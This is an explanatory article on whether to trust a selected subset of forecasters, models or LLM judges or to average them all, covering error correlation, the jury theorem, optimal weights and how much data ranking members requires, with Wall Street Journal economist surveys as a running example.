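# Choosing a Trusted Subset of Models or Judges Versus Averaging Them All

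## What are the choices when several models or judges disagree?

When several forecasters, statistical models or judges answer the same question, their answers usually differ, and anyone relying on them has to turn those answers into one. The group whose answers are used is called an ensemble, and each forecaster, model or judge in it is a member. The most basic method is the simple average, which gives every member the same weight. For categorical answers, such as "yes" or "no", the equivalent is the majority vote. The alternative is to use a selected subset, giving equal weight to a few trusted members and ignoring the rest. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and economists all face this choice, as do machine-learning engineers who prune large ensembles of trained models and people who use panels of LLM judges (large language models that grade the outputs of other models).

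In January 2006, a reader of the *Wall Street Journal* faced a choice between trusting a few forecasters and averaging them all. Twice a year the newspaper printed the predictions of some 50 economists and ranked them by the accuracy of their previous predictions. Sung Won Sohn ranked first for the second half of 2005, and the *Journal* named him the country's most accurate economist, according to CSU Channel Islands (2012), the university where he later taught. For the first half of 2006, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

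Instead of following him, the reader could have averaged the forecasts of all 56 economists in the January survey, or only those of the handful with the best records. CJR's *The Journal Provides Yet Another Senseless Survey* (2006), a press critic's complaint about the survey, reports that the forecasts of first-quarter growth ran from 2.2 to 4.7 percent, with an average of 3.6.

One bad half-year is no better evidence about whether to choose Sohn than one good one. In *Evaluating Wall Street Journal Survey Forecasters* (2002), Eisenbeis, Waggoner and Zha at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta rescored the same panel using their own method. Over nine surveys from 1998 to the start of 2002, Sohn's average rank was about 25th, near the middle of the panel, with a standard deviation of 17 places. He came 52nd in the last of those surveys, but the *Journal* placed him in its top five in 2010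 and third of 52 for his forecasts of 2011. When ranks vary this much, a single first place is little help in predicting the next rank.

### One formula, different weights

All three options come from the same formula. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_N be the answers of the N members, and give each member a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The combined answer is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Following the top forecaster puts a weight of 1 on that person and 0 on everyone else. Averaging the best k forecasters puts a weight of 1/k on each of them and 0 on the others. Averaging the whole panel of N puts a weight of 1/N on each member. Suppose five economists, listed from best past record to worst, forecast growth of 3.0, 3.4, 4.1, 2.4 and 3.1 percent. The top forecaster's answer is 3.0 percent, the average of the top three is 3.5 percent, and the average of all five is 3.2 percent.

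Relying on one expert means using k = 1 of the N available judges, and averaging them all means using k = N, so the practical problem is choosing k. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman describe using a subset as a balance between the benefit of pooling information and the harm of including less accurate judgments. Mannes, Soll and Larrick call such a subset a "select crowd" in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014).

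Votes can be weighted in the same way. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, simple voting gives a weight of 1 to everyone who labelled an image. The selection methods tested there reduce some people's weight to 0 because of their results on earlier training images. Weights can also be unequal, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but this requires estimating a separate number for each member, while choosing a subset only requires deciding whom to include.

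### Terms for being wrong

An error is a member's answer minus the true value. If a member forecasts growth of 3.5 percent and actual growth is 3.0 percent, the error is +0.5. Bias is a member's average error over many questions. An economist whose forecasts are on average half a point too high has a bias of +0.5, even if some are close and others far off. Variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average, and is calculated as their mean squared distance from it. If two economists both have zero bias, but one misses by 0.2 points in either direction and the other by 2, the second has a hundred times the variance.

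Correlation measures how closely two members' errors move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. If two economists rely on the same oil-price forecast, both will tend to predict too much inflation when oil turns out cheaper than forecast and too little when it turns out more expensive, so their errors are positively correlated. Averaging their predictions removes little of the error they share.

In a majority vote, the most common answer wins, so if three of five judges call an essay plagiarised, that is the panel's verdict. Voting on questions with two possible answers is likely to help when members are right more than half the time on average and make different mistakes, which are the usual conditions given in *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*. For example, when three members each get two of three questions right, the majority is right on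 all three if each member misses a different question. If they all miss the same question, the majority misses it too and does no better than any one member.

Scoring members requires a gold label, the answer treated as correct. For a medical image, it might be a senior specialist's diagnosis. Gold labels can be wrong, or can change. Statistical agencies revise their economic figures, so Eisenbeis and colleagues had to choose which version to score forecasters against. They used the data available to the *Journal* when it drew up its rankings. A forecaster who looked accurate against those figures might look less accurate against the revised ones.

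Held-out data are questions set aside for testing. Someone who picks the three best economists based on their 2005 forecasts should judge the trio on its 2006 forecasts, which played no part in the choice.

Forecasts are often probabilities, and the most common score for these is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. This scale runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Some studies instead add up the squared differences for every possible outcome, counting both "rain" and "no rain". This doubles the score for a two-way question, so the scale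 runs from 0 to 2 and always saying 50 percent scores 0.5. A score of 0.3 is therefore worse than always saying 50 percent on the first scale but better on the second.

### Grounds for choosing members

The most obvious reason to trust a member is its measured accuracy on past questions. Measuring this requires enough questions with known answers for luck to even out. It also requires a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change the rankings considerably. The *Journal* divided each error by the actual value, so when growth was close to zero, a small miss on growth could outweigh all the other errors. Eisenbeis and colleagues instead allowed for how hard each variable is to forecast and how the variables tend to move together. In the July 1999 survey, the economist whom the *Journal* ranked third came 19th by their method, and the one it ranked 37th came sixth.

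Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment, since people who often make extreme predictions will occasionally get one right. They examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters who had big successes by going against the prevailing view were the worst over the long run.

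Another way to decide which members to trust is by how closely their answers agree with the others', so a persistent outlier loses trust. This method needs only the members' own answers and no gold labels, which makes it attractive where correct answers are expensive or arrive late, as is often the case for LLM judges. However, members who make the same mistakes also agree with each other. Judged by agreement, the economists on the *Journal*'s panel would have looked reliable in January 2001, when, as Eisenbeis and colleagues note, their forecasts were fairly close together and all systematically off the mark.

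Finally, one can choose members for their complementarity, meaning how often each is right when the others are wrong. For numerical forecasts, the equivalent is choosing members whose errors offset each other. Suppose that over two years Anna's and Ben's errors are both +1 and then −1, while Carla's are −1.5 and then +1.5. Carla is the least accurate of the three, but the average of her forecasts and Anna's misses by only 0.25 each year, while the average of Anna's and Ben's still misses by 1.

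The size of each person's typical error would not reveal this, and would favour Ben. Finding it requires a joint record of everyone's answers to the same questions, showing who was wrong on which questions and, for numerical answers, in which direction. Such records are harder to get than individual scores, because members join late, drop out or skip questions. They also involve many more estimates, since a panel of 56 economists has 56 track records but 1,540 pairs, each with its own error correlation.

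### Better than whom?

People who say that a crowd is wiser than its members may be comparing it with the average member, the member who looked best in advance, or the member who turned out to be best once the answers were known.

For numerical answers, the error of the simple average is never larger than the members' average error, because errors in opposite directions cancel and errors in the same direction average out. If two members guess 2 and 6 and the truth is 4, each is off by 2 and their average is exactly right. If they guess 5 and 7, they are off by 1 and 3, and their average is off by 2, the same as their average error. The guarantee also holds for squared errors, and therefore for Brier scores, so a study that only compares the simple average with the average member has mostly confirmed a mathematical fact, though the size of the gain is still informative. A majority vote can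 do worse than the average member. If three members each answer only one of three questions correctly, and each gets a different one right, the majority is wrong on all three.

For someone choosing an adviser, the relevant comparison is between the group's average and the member who looks best in advance. In January 2006, people could know that Sohn ranked first, but not how he would do over the next six months. *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, summarising decades of research, reports that averages typically outperform one person's guess, even when that person has a very good track record.

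In hindsight, at least one individual has usually beaten the group. The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All* (2007) compared individual economists with the median forecast. Of the 79 who forecast growth, 22 had a better record than the median, as did 14 of the 74 who forecast inflation. Other groups have been harder to beat. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 96 percent of the experts who forecast the outcomes of 15 experimental treatments did worse than the group's average forecast. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, individual forecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.466, where lower is better and chance performance was 0.465. The plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals did better.

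Those six, or the 22 growth forecasters, do not show that anyone should have ignored the group, because they were identified only afterwards. If 64 people each guess six coin tosses at random, on average one of them will get all six right, but that is no reason to trust that person's seventh guess. Such luck is more likely when there are fewer questions. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, which used 1,000 questions, found that the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individuals on single questions, but at about the 85th when it compared performance over whole topics.

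The same objection applies more strongly to subsets chosen in hindsight, because there are so many of them. A panel of 56 economists contains 27,720 trios, and the one that did best will almost always have beaten the full average, even if none of the economists had real skill. A subset's results count in its favor only on held-out questions, scored after the choice of members is final.

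## Why does averaging help, and how do shared errors limit it?

Averaging reduces the errors that differ between models or judges, but not the errors they share. A short formula gives the remaining error for a simple average.

### The error of a simple average

Suppose N equally good forecasters all have the same bias, b. Each forecaster's errors vary around b from question to question with variance s², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r.

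The error of the simple average is the average of the N individual errors. Its bias is still b, because averaging N copies of the same number changes nothing. To find its variance, add up the variances and covariances of all the errors and divide by N². There are N variances, each equal to s², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². This gives

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

The expected squared error is the squared bias plus this variance:

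b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Only the term containing N shrinks as the group grows. With no bias, s² = 1 and r = 0.4, the expected squared error is 1 for a single forecaster, 0.52 for the average of five and 0.467 for the average of nine. Averaging a panel of 56, the size of the *Wall Street Journal*'s in January 2006, would reduce it to 0.411, and no panel could get below 0.4.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
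|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.467 | 0.822 |
| 56 | 0.018 | 0.411 | 0.804 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few forecasters. At r = 0.4, going from one forecaster to five removes 0.48 of the error, going from five to nine removes another 0.053, and a tenth forecaster removes less than 0.007. A shared bias of 0.5 would add 0.25 to every number in the table. If the biases differ, only their average remains, so the biases of a forecaster who is usually half a point too high and one who is usually half a point too low cancel out.

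Correlations can also be negative. Two unbiased forecasters with r = −1 always miss by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average is always exactly right. In a larger group, this can't hold for every pair, because if Ben and Carla both err in the opposite direction to Anna, they err in the same direction as each other. If all pairs in a group of N have the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), which is −0.125 for nine members.

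The formula also explains why the best kind of member depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in small groups, while large groups should consist mainly of the type whose members' forecasts vary together least. Suppose economists from one school have s² = 1 and r = 0.6, and economists from another have s² = 1.3 and r = 0.3. The first school has the lower error with one or two forecasters. With three, the second school's error is lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.73. As the group grows further, the second school's error falls toward 0.39, while the first school's never drops below 0.6.

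### The effective number of members

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of members. The average of n independent forecasters has variance s²/n, and setting this equal to the variance of N correlated forecasters gives

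n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

Nine forecasters with r = 0.4 are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent ones. All 56 would be equivalent to 2.4. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, or 2.5 here, however many forecasters are added. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that an additional correlated expert usually contributes surprisingly little.

The effective number does not account for shared bias, because r only measures how errors vary together around their averages. Nine forecasters could all be about two points too high and still have almost uncorrelated errors, which would give an effective number close to nine.

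Human experts' judgments are often highly correlated. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages the magazine sold each year from 1965 to 1978. They all received the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

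Correlation between estimates differs from correlation between errors, since two people who both know the subject will agree simply because of that knowledge. Robin Hogarth's 1978 formula allows for this by using each expert's correlation with the true values. According to Broomell and Budescu, it is essentially equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's. Putting the *Time* correlation into the formula for n gives 13/8.2, or about 1.6. In Hogarth's version, correlation with the truth improves by a factor of the square root of this number, so the average of all 13 estimates would have a correlation with actual sales only about 1.26 times that of a typical person's estimates.

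To explain where such correlations come from, Broomell and Budescu modelled each expert's judgment as a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, plus random noise. Experts become more correlated when they weight the cues similarly, but the correlation among the cues also matters a great deal. If one doctor relies on a blood test and another on a scan, they will still tend to agree if the test and the scan usually point to the same diagnosis. Noise lowers the correlation, so an erratic expert is less correlated with colleagues than a careful one. This is little reason to prefer the erratic expert, because noise also raises s².

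### Why more disagreement is not always better

The formula for the expected error requires assumptions about the members. Another result needs none, and holds exactly for any set of numerical answers to a single question:

squared error of the average = members' mean squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' answers and their mean. In 1994, Krogh and Vedelsby derived this identity for ensembles of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and called the spread "ambiguity". The social scientist Scott Page later popularised the identity as the "diversity prediction theorem".

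The identity follows from writing each member's error as its difference from the group's average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which is twice their product. The cross terms add up to zero across the group because the members' differences from their average cancel. The members' mean squared error therefore equals the spread plus the squared error of the average, which is the identity rearranged.

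In the earlier example, five economists forecast growth of 3.0, 3.4, 4.1, 2.4 and 3.1 percent, an average of 3.2. If actual growth is 3.0 percent, their mean squared error is 0.348 and their spread is 0.308. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the average forecast's error, 0.2.

The identity is consistent with the earlier formula. For N equally good members, the expected spread is s²(1 − r)(N − 1)/N, so nine members with s² = 1 and r = 0.4 have an expected spread of 0.533. Subtracting that from 1 gives the 0.467 in the table. If the members' accuracy stays the same, lower correlation means more spread and a better average.

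More disagreement doesn't always make a group's average more accurate, because changing the members' answers usually changes both terms on the right-hand side. Suppose the fifth economist forecasts 8.1 percent instead of 3.1. The spread rises from 0.308 to 4.108, but the mean squared error rises more, from 0.348 to 5.548. The average is now 4.2, and its error has grown from 0.2 to 1.2.

Krogh and Vedelsby say that more disagreement improves an ensemble if it doesn't increase the individual members' errors on new cases. That condition is hard to meet in practice. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple square wave and tried to make them disagree more by withholding different examples from each. When they withheld 40 of the 200 examples, each network had less to learn from, and the ensemble's error was the same as with none withheld. In other versions of the experiment, withholding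 examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Anyone can calculate the spread without knowing the right answer. Since a squared error cannot be negative, the members' mean squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that at least some members are far from the truth, but members can also agree closely and still be far from it, as the *Journal*'s panel was in January 2001.

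### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for large groups on yes-or-no questions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

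Suppose nine independent voters are each right 68 percent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which has probability

Σ C(9, k) × 0.68ᵏ × 0.32⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The result is about 87 percent. With three such voters it would be 76 percent, and with 25 it would be about 97 percent. In a very large group, close to 68 percent of the votes on any question would be correct, so the majority would almost never lose.

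By the same argument, majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the nine voters is right only 32 percent of the time, the majority is right about 13 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

The theorem's assumption that votes are independent is problematic. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their votes can still be correlated because they have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so if a key witness lies convincingly, many jurors will make the same mistake. Shared training, shared concepts and even a hot courtroom can have similar effects. The entry rejects the idea that a huge group becomes infallible.

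Considering only cases with the same common causes can make jurors' errors independent but violate the theorem's assumption about individual accuracy. Among trials with a convincing liar, for instance, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but each juror is probably wrong more often than right. The entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

### The error that remains however many people vote

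Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much error is left when votes are correlated. In their model, each question has a hidden level of ease, U, which is the same for every voter and follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Each voter's score on the question combines this ease with some independent noise of the voter's own, ξ, which is also standard normal:

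score = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ

The scores of any two voters then have correlation r. A voter is wrong when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(1 − a), a cutoff that gives every voter the same overall accuracy, a. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

For a question of known ease, only the independent noise remains, so in a very large group the proportion of wrong votes is close to one voter's chance of being wrong on that question. The majority fails on exactly those questions where this chance is above one half, which happens when √r × U is below the cutoff. The probability of drawing such a question is

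Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r)

and the majority's error cannot fall below this however many voters join.

For voters who are right 80 percent of the time, the cutoff is about −0.84. If r = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −1.19, and the error floor is about 12 percent. If r = 0.25, the floor is about 5 percent. It falls to zero as r approaches 0, as in Condorcet's theorem, and rises to 20 percent, the error of a single voter, as r approaches 1. For voters who are right 68 percent of the time, the floor at r = 0.5 is about 25 percent, roughly twice the error of nine equally accurate independent voters.

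Turkmen and colleagues show that no way of counting the votes beats majority voting when true and false statements are equally common and all voters are alike. The correlation r is between the voters' hidden scores, so it isn't directly comparable with a correlation between their recorded mistakes. When two voters are each right 80 percent of the time and r = 0.5, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.29.

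Turkmen and colleagues tested this kind of statistical model on the answers of 12 language models to medical questions, fitting a separate correlation for each pair of language models. Errors simulated from the fitted model closely matched the real ones in how often any given number of language models got the same question wrong. This supports the general approach, but the formula for the floor also assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is rarely true.

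### When a larger majority does worse

In the model with hidden ease, extra voters eventually stop helping but never reduce accuracy, though they can with other mixtures of questions. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, studies groups that face a mixture of easy questions, which most people get right, and difficult ones, which most people get wrong. It finds that the majority vote's average accuracy over all the questions is often highest in groups of moderate size.

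Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, gives estimates of how often individuals are right on each kind of question in several fields. In medicine they are 81 percent for easy cases and 41 percent for difficult ones. Suppose 60 percent of cases are easy and that, for each kind of case, the doctors' mistakes are independent. The accuracy of the majority is then:

| Doctors | Easy cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
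|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 41% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 91% | 37% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 70.4% |
| 7 | 97% | 31% | 70.7% |
| 9 | 98% | 29% | 70.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Extra doctors help with the easy cases and hurt with the difficult ones. With seven doctors, the majority is already right on nearly all the easy cases, so adding more helps little there but can still make the majority much worse on the difficult cases. A very large group gets every easy case right and every difficult case wrong, which makes it less accurate than a single doctor.

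A moderately sized group does best when individuals are well above 50 percent accuracy on easy questions, only slightly below it on difficult ones, and right more than half the time overall. Galesic's estimates for easy and difficult questions fit this pattern in elections (88 and 34 percent), economics (86 and 43 percent) and general knowledge (86 and 38 percent). Other mixtures favour either a very large group or a single person.

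The Santa Fe Institute's press release about the research, *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), says that groups of around five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones. But the best size depends on the mixture of questions. If 80 percent of the medical cases were easy instead of 60 percent, the best size would be 11. The differences near the best size are also small. In the example above, groups of five, seven and nine doctors are within half a percentage point of each other.

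This result differs from that of the hidden-ease model because of how common mildly misleading questions are. Adding two voters to a group raises the majority's accuracy on a question that individuals get right 59 percent of the time by exactly as much as it lowers it on a question they get right 41 percent of the time. Larger groups never do worse if, at every distance from 50 percent, questions above 50 percent are at least as common as questions below it. The hidden-ease model meets this condition whenever the voters' overall accuracy is above one half. The medical example has many questions at 41 percent and none at 59, so the harm eventually outweighs the benefit.

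None of this applies to averages of numerical estimates from equally good members, whose expected squared error never rises as the group grows. In a vote, however, a slight majority for the wrong answer makes the result completely wrong. In related work on animal behaviour, Kao and Couzin (2014) found that small groups can make the most accurate decisions because their randomness helps them avoid the harmful effects of correlated information.

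### The average against a single member

When members share errors, relying on one good member might be better than averaging them all. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) works out when this is true for numerical estimates. The paper defines a crowd as wise if the expected squared error of its combined estimate is no larger than that of one member drawn at random. The draw can favour skilled members, which makes the test harder to pass than a comparison with the average member. Members can also be biased, correlated or unequal in skill.

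The simple average usually passes this test. It can fail when the draw strongly favours skilled members, but then some other set of weights, fixed in advance, always makes the crowd wise. Even when the members are biased, Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that combining their estimates is almost always better than trying to pick the best person, unless that person can be identified with certainty. In a reanalysis of a sports-betting experiment, they found that the crowd was biased and not very accurate, but still did better than individuals.

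They also found that a crowd improves most on its individual members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so adding a less skilled person whose predictions differ from everyone else's can help more than adding a more skilled one. A follow-up, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015), shows that in large groups diversity trades off linearly against accuracy.

Averaging every forecaster can be more accurate than using any one of them, yet less accurate than averaging a well-chosen few. Suppose four unbiased forecasters make independent errors, two with a variance of 1 and two with a variance of 4. A forecaster drawn at random has an expected squared error of 2.5. Averaging all four reduces this to (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/16, or 0.625, which is better than even the best individual. Averaging just the two more accurate forecasters reduces it further, to 0.5.

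## When does leaving a member out lower the error, and how much evidence does that take?

In the last example, dropping the two weaker forecasters improved the average. In other cases, whether leaving someone out helps depends on how accurate that person and the rest of the group are, and on how much their errors overlap. If we knew these exactly, we could decide with a short calculation. In practice, people estimate them from past questions, and poor estimates can add more error than selection removes.

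### A test for adding one member

Suppose the simple average of N members has a mean squared error of V. A newcomer has a mean squared error of s², and c is the mean product of the newcomer's error and the average's error. If the newcomer joins, the new average's error is N times the old average's error plus the newcomer's error, all divided by N + 1. Its mean squared error is therefore

(N²V + 2Nc + s²) / (N + 1)²

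This is less than V exactly when

s² + 2Nc < (2N + 1)V

*When Networks Disagree* (Perrone and Cooper, 1992) gave this test for averages of neural networks. It also works for biased members, because mean squared errors and mean products include bias. The test can also be used to decide whether to drop an existing member, by calculating V and c for the rest of the group and checking whether that member would pass if it were new.

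In the example of Anna, Ben and Carla, Anna's errors of +1 and −1 give V = 1, so the right-hand side of the test is 3. Ben makes the same errors, so s² and c are both 1, the left-hand side is also 3, and adding him changes nothing. Carla's errors of −1.5 and +1.5 give s² = 2.25 and c = −1.5. Her left-hand side is −0.75, well below 3, so she passes the test.

For example, an average might have four unbiased members, each with an error variance of 1. If all errors are independent, V is 0.25 and c is 0, so a newcomer helps if s² is below 9 × 0.25, or 2.25. Even a newcomer with twice the error variance of the existing members would improve the average. If all errors, including the newcomer's, correlate at 0.5, then V is 0.625 and c is 0.5s. The condition becomes s² + 4s < 5.625, so the newcomer's error variance must be below about 1.2.

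The table gives the largest error variance a new member can have and still lower the error, when the existing members each have a variance of 1 and every pair has correlation r.

| Existing members | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| No limit | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In a large group with correlated errors, a newcomer who shares those errors must be about as accurate as the other members to lower the group's error, because little independent noise is left to cancel. A newcomer with independent errors can be much less accurate and still help. If the four members' errors correlate at 0.5 with each other but not at all with the newcomer's, the limit is 9 × 0.625, or about 5.6.

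Testing removals one at a time can miss a better group. In the example with variances of 1, 1, 4 and 4, dropping one of the weaker forecasters raises the expected squared error from 0.625 to 0.667, so this method would keep all four. Dropping both lowers the error to 0.5. Trying every subset avoids this, but N members have 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is more than a million for 20 members. Perrone and Cooper suggest ranking the members by mean squared error and working down the list, adding each one that passes the test. This finds the best pair in the example.

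### The best possible weights

When members are only added or dropped, everyone in the group gets the same weight. If the weights can differ, the best combination depends on the error covariance matrix, C, which has a row and a column for each member. Each entry is the mean product of two members' errors, so the diagonal entries are the members' own mean squared errors.

At the best weights, every member's error has the same mean product with the combined error. If one member's product were higher than another's, moving a little weight from the first to the second would reduce the combined squared error. Together with the requirement that the weights add up to 1, this gives

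w = C⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. In other words, each member's weight is the sum of its row in C⁻¹, divided by the sum of all the entries in C⁻¹. The resulting mean squared error is 1 divided by that same total.

For unbiased members with independent errors, the weights are proportional to 1 divided by each member's variance. The four forecasters would get weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the expected squared error would be 0.4. This is lower than the error from averaging all four or from averaging only the best two.

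Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, studied the case of two forecasts. If two unbiased members have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ (the square roots of their error variances) and correlation r, the first member's best weight is

w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

and the second member's is 1 − w₁. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Above that ratio, the weaker member's weight is negative.

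With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the ratio is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.6, the stronger member's weight is 2.8/2.6, or about 1.08, and the weaker member's is about −0.08. If the stronger member forecasts growth of 3.0 percent and the weaker one 4.3 percent, the best combined forecast is 2.9 percent, lower than both.

This makes sense because the weaker member tends to make the same errors as the stronger one, but larger. When the stronger member's forecast is one point too high, the weaker member's is on average 1.2 points too high. So if the weaker member's forecast is above the stronger member's, that suggests the stronger one is too high as well. But the gain is small. The best weights give an error variance of 0.985, compared with 1 for the stronger member alone and 1.85 for the simple average.

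### Why an extra member need never hurt

Someone who knows C exactly and uses the best weights can never raise the error by adding a member, because they can give it a weight of zero. Perrone and Cooper make this point about subsets of networks, and Huang and colleagues prove that with unlimited past data the optimal weights never do worse than the simple average. The case for leaving members out therefore rests on practical constraints.

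Equal weights are one reason that leaving a member out can lower the error. In the four-forecaster example, a simple average gives each weaker forecaster a weight of 0.25. The best weight is 0.1, so leaving them out, which gives them a weight of 0, is closer. If the weaker member's best weight is negative, as in the example with a correlation of 0.6, leaving that member out gives the lowest error possible without negative weights.

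Another reason to leave a member out is to save experts' fees or computing time, since the small gain from a tenth similar forecaster may not be worth either. Perrone and Cooper trained networks to recognise characters and found that the ensemble's performance levelled off after six or eight networks.

Nobody knows C, so people have to estimate it from past questions, or at least estimate which members are more accurate. Both can take a surprising amount of data.

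### How many questions it takes to rank two members

Suppose one judge is right 72 percent of the time and another 70 percent, and their errors are independent. After n questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of

(0.72 × 0.28 + 0.70 × 0.30) / n = 0.4116 / n

With 100 questions, the standard deviation of the difference is 6.4 percentage points, more than three times the true gap. The better judge comes out ahead about 62 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. With 2,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points and the better judge comes out ahead about 92 percent of the time.

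Doubling the gap between the judges' accuracies cuts the number of questions needed to detect it to roughly a quarter. If the judges' true accuracies were 72 and 62 percent, 100 questions would rank them correctly about 93 percent of the time.

Scoring both judges on the same questions helps when their errors are positively correlated. Only questions that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores. With independent errors, there are about 41 such questions in every 100. If the errors correlate at 0.5, there are about 21, and the better judge gets about 11 of them right and the weaker one about 9. The gap still averages two points, but its variance is half as large. The chance of ranking the judges correctly rises to about 67 percent after 100 questions and 98 percent after 2,000.

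Correlation between judges makes them easier to rank, but only when they all answer the same questions. If each judge answers a different random set, one may get an easier set. Correlation also makes the judges less useful to combine.

Choosing the wrong one of these two judges lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. Choosing a small subset from a larger panel can do more harm, because it also loses some of the benefit of averaging. Suppose nine forecasters are equally good, and their errors have a variance of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.4. Any ranking of them is pure luck, and keeping only the top three raises the expected squared error from 0.467 to 0.6. Three forecasters with the same correlations would need error variances of about 0.78 to match the full panel.

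### Why the winner's score is too high

The member with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. If 20 judges are each right 70 percent of the time and each answers 100 questions, the highest score will average about 78 percent. The winner's expected score on the next 100 questions is still 70 percent. With 2,000 questions, the highest score would average only about 72 percent, because luck has less effect on longer tests.

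When true accuracy does vary, past scores are informative, but they exaggerate the differences. This is regression toward the mean. If true accuracies and measurement errors both roughly follow bell curves, the best estimate of a member's true accuracy is

panel mean + k × (score − panel mean)

where k is the variance of true accuracy divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. Suppose judges' true accuracies have a mean of 70 percent and a standard deviation of three points. After 100 questions, k is about 0.3, so a judge who scored 80 percent probably has a true accuracy of about 73. After 2,000 questions, k is about 0.9, and the estimate for the same score is about 79.

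The correction can also change the ranking when members have answered different numbers of questions. On the same panel, a judge who scored 80 percent on 20 questions has an estimated accuracy of about 71 percent. One who scored 76 percent on 500 questions has an estimated accuracy of about 74 percent and is the better choice.

Perrone and Cooper make a similar point about the common practice of training many networks and keeping only the one with the best test score. The test data are a random sample, so another network may do better on new data. As with subsets chosen in hindsight, the winner can be scored fairly only on held-out questions.

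### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have worked on this problem since Bates and Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, weighting each by its past errors. The combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Later researchers developed more elaborate ways to estimate the weights, but simple averages often did better. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviews two decades of this work. In one forecasting competition covering 1,001 economic time series, the simple average did better than the one other combination method tested.

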